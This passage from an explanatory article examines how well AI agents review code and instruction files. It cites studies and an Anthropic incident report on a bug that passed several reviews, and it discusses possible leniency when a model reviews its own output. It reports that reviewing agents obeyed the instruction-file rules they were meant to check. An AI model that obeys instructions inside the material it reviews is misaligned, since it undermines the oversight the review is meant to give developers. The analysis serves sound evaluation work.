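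The best of the three agents also found only 10 of 199 concerns about factual mistakes, such as a wrong description of what a command does. None of them found any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed. An agent that accepted such an instruction when reviewing code would therefore have had little chance of catching it when reviewing the file that contained it.

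The reviewing agents also loaded the instruction file as part of their own instructions, and in several cases obeyed the rules they were supposed to check. A team could avoid this by having the reviewer follow the version already in the main code and treat the proposed version as ordinary text, but that would not help with a wrong rule that had already been merged.

### A bug that passed review at Anthropic

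Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in the company's own code that reviewers missed. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

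The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic released the change on March 26 and fixed the bug on April 10, after spending more than a week finding and confirming the cause.

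Anthropic then ran its Code Review product on the original pull requests. When given the repositories needed for full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests a stronger model can catch bugs that an earlier one misses. But the bug arose from how several parts of the system worked together, so the extra repositories may have mattered as much as the model. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without them. It is now adding support for reviews that use multiple repositories.

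Anthropic also doesn't state how many times it ran each model or what else the models reported, so luck may have played a part. It doesn't identify the model that wrote the original automated reviews, or say whether those reviews could block a merge or whether Claude wrote the faulty code. Both the author and the reviewers missed the bug, but without these details it can't be confirmed as a case of two models sharing a blind spot.

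Two other changes contributed to users' complaints. Anthropic had lowered the model's default amount of reasoning, and later instructed it to keep its answers short. Code review could hardly have stopped either change, because the software did what its developers intended. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the second change, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

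### Two comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares similar changes with and without a blocking reviewer and counts the defects that reach users. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because it tracked reverts and later fixes while automated review spread through a company. But agents were also taking over most of the code writing, and people were commenting less. The automated reviewers may have stopped some defects while people missed others that they would once have caught, leaving the total unchanged.

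A company could separate these effects by making the reviewer's verdict binding on a random half of its pull requests and only recording it on the rest. Suppose blocking cut the share of changes that later prove defective from 2% to 1%. The company would need about 2,300 pull requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cloudflare's reviewer handles about ten times that total in a month, so a large company would have enough data. But it would have to let through some changes that its reviewer had objected to.

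The other missing figure is the false-pass rate for each pairing of author and reviewer. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other products. The higher count doesn't rule out leniency, because Copilot's own changes may have been larger or worse, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect. The same reviewer can also respond differently to different authors. CodeRabbit suggested refactoring in 35% of its comments on changes by Claude Code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on changes by Copilot. Nobody can tell which set of reviews was more accurate without knowing what was wrong with the code.

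To calculate false-pass rates, researchers would need to know which approved changes were defective, and to compare same-model with cross-model review, they would need to know which models were used. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and having known models review them. This would provide both pieces of information, but the planted defects could leave out mistakes that the model doesn't recognise as mistakes, as those in Song's experiment did.
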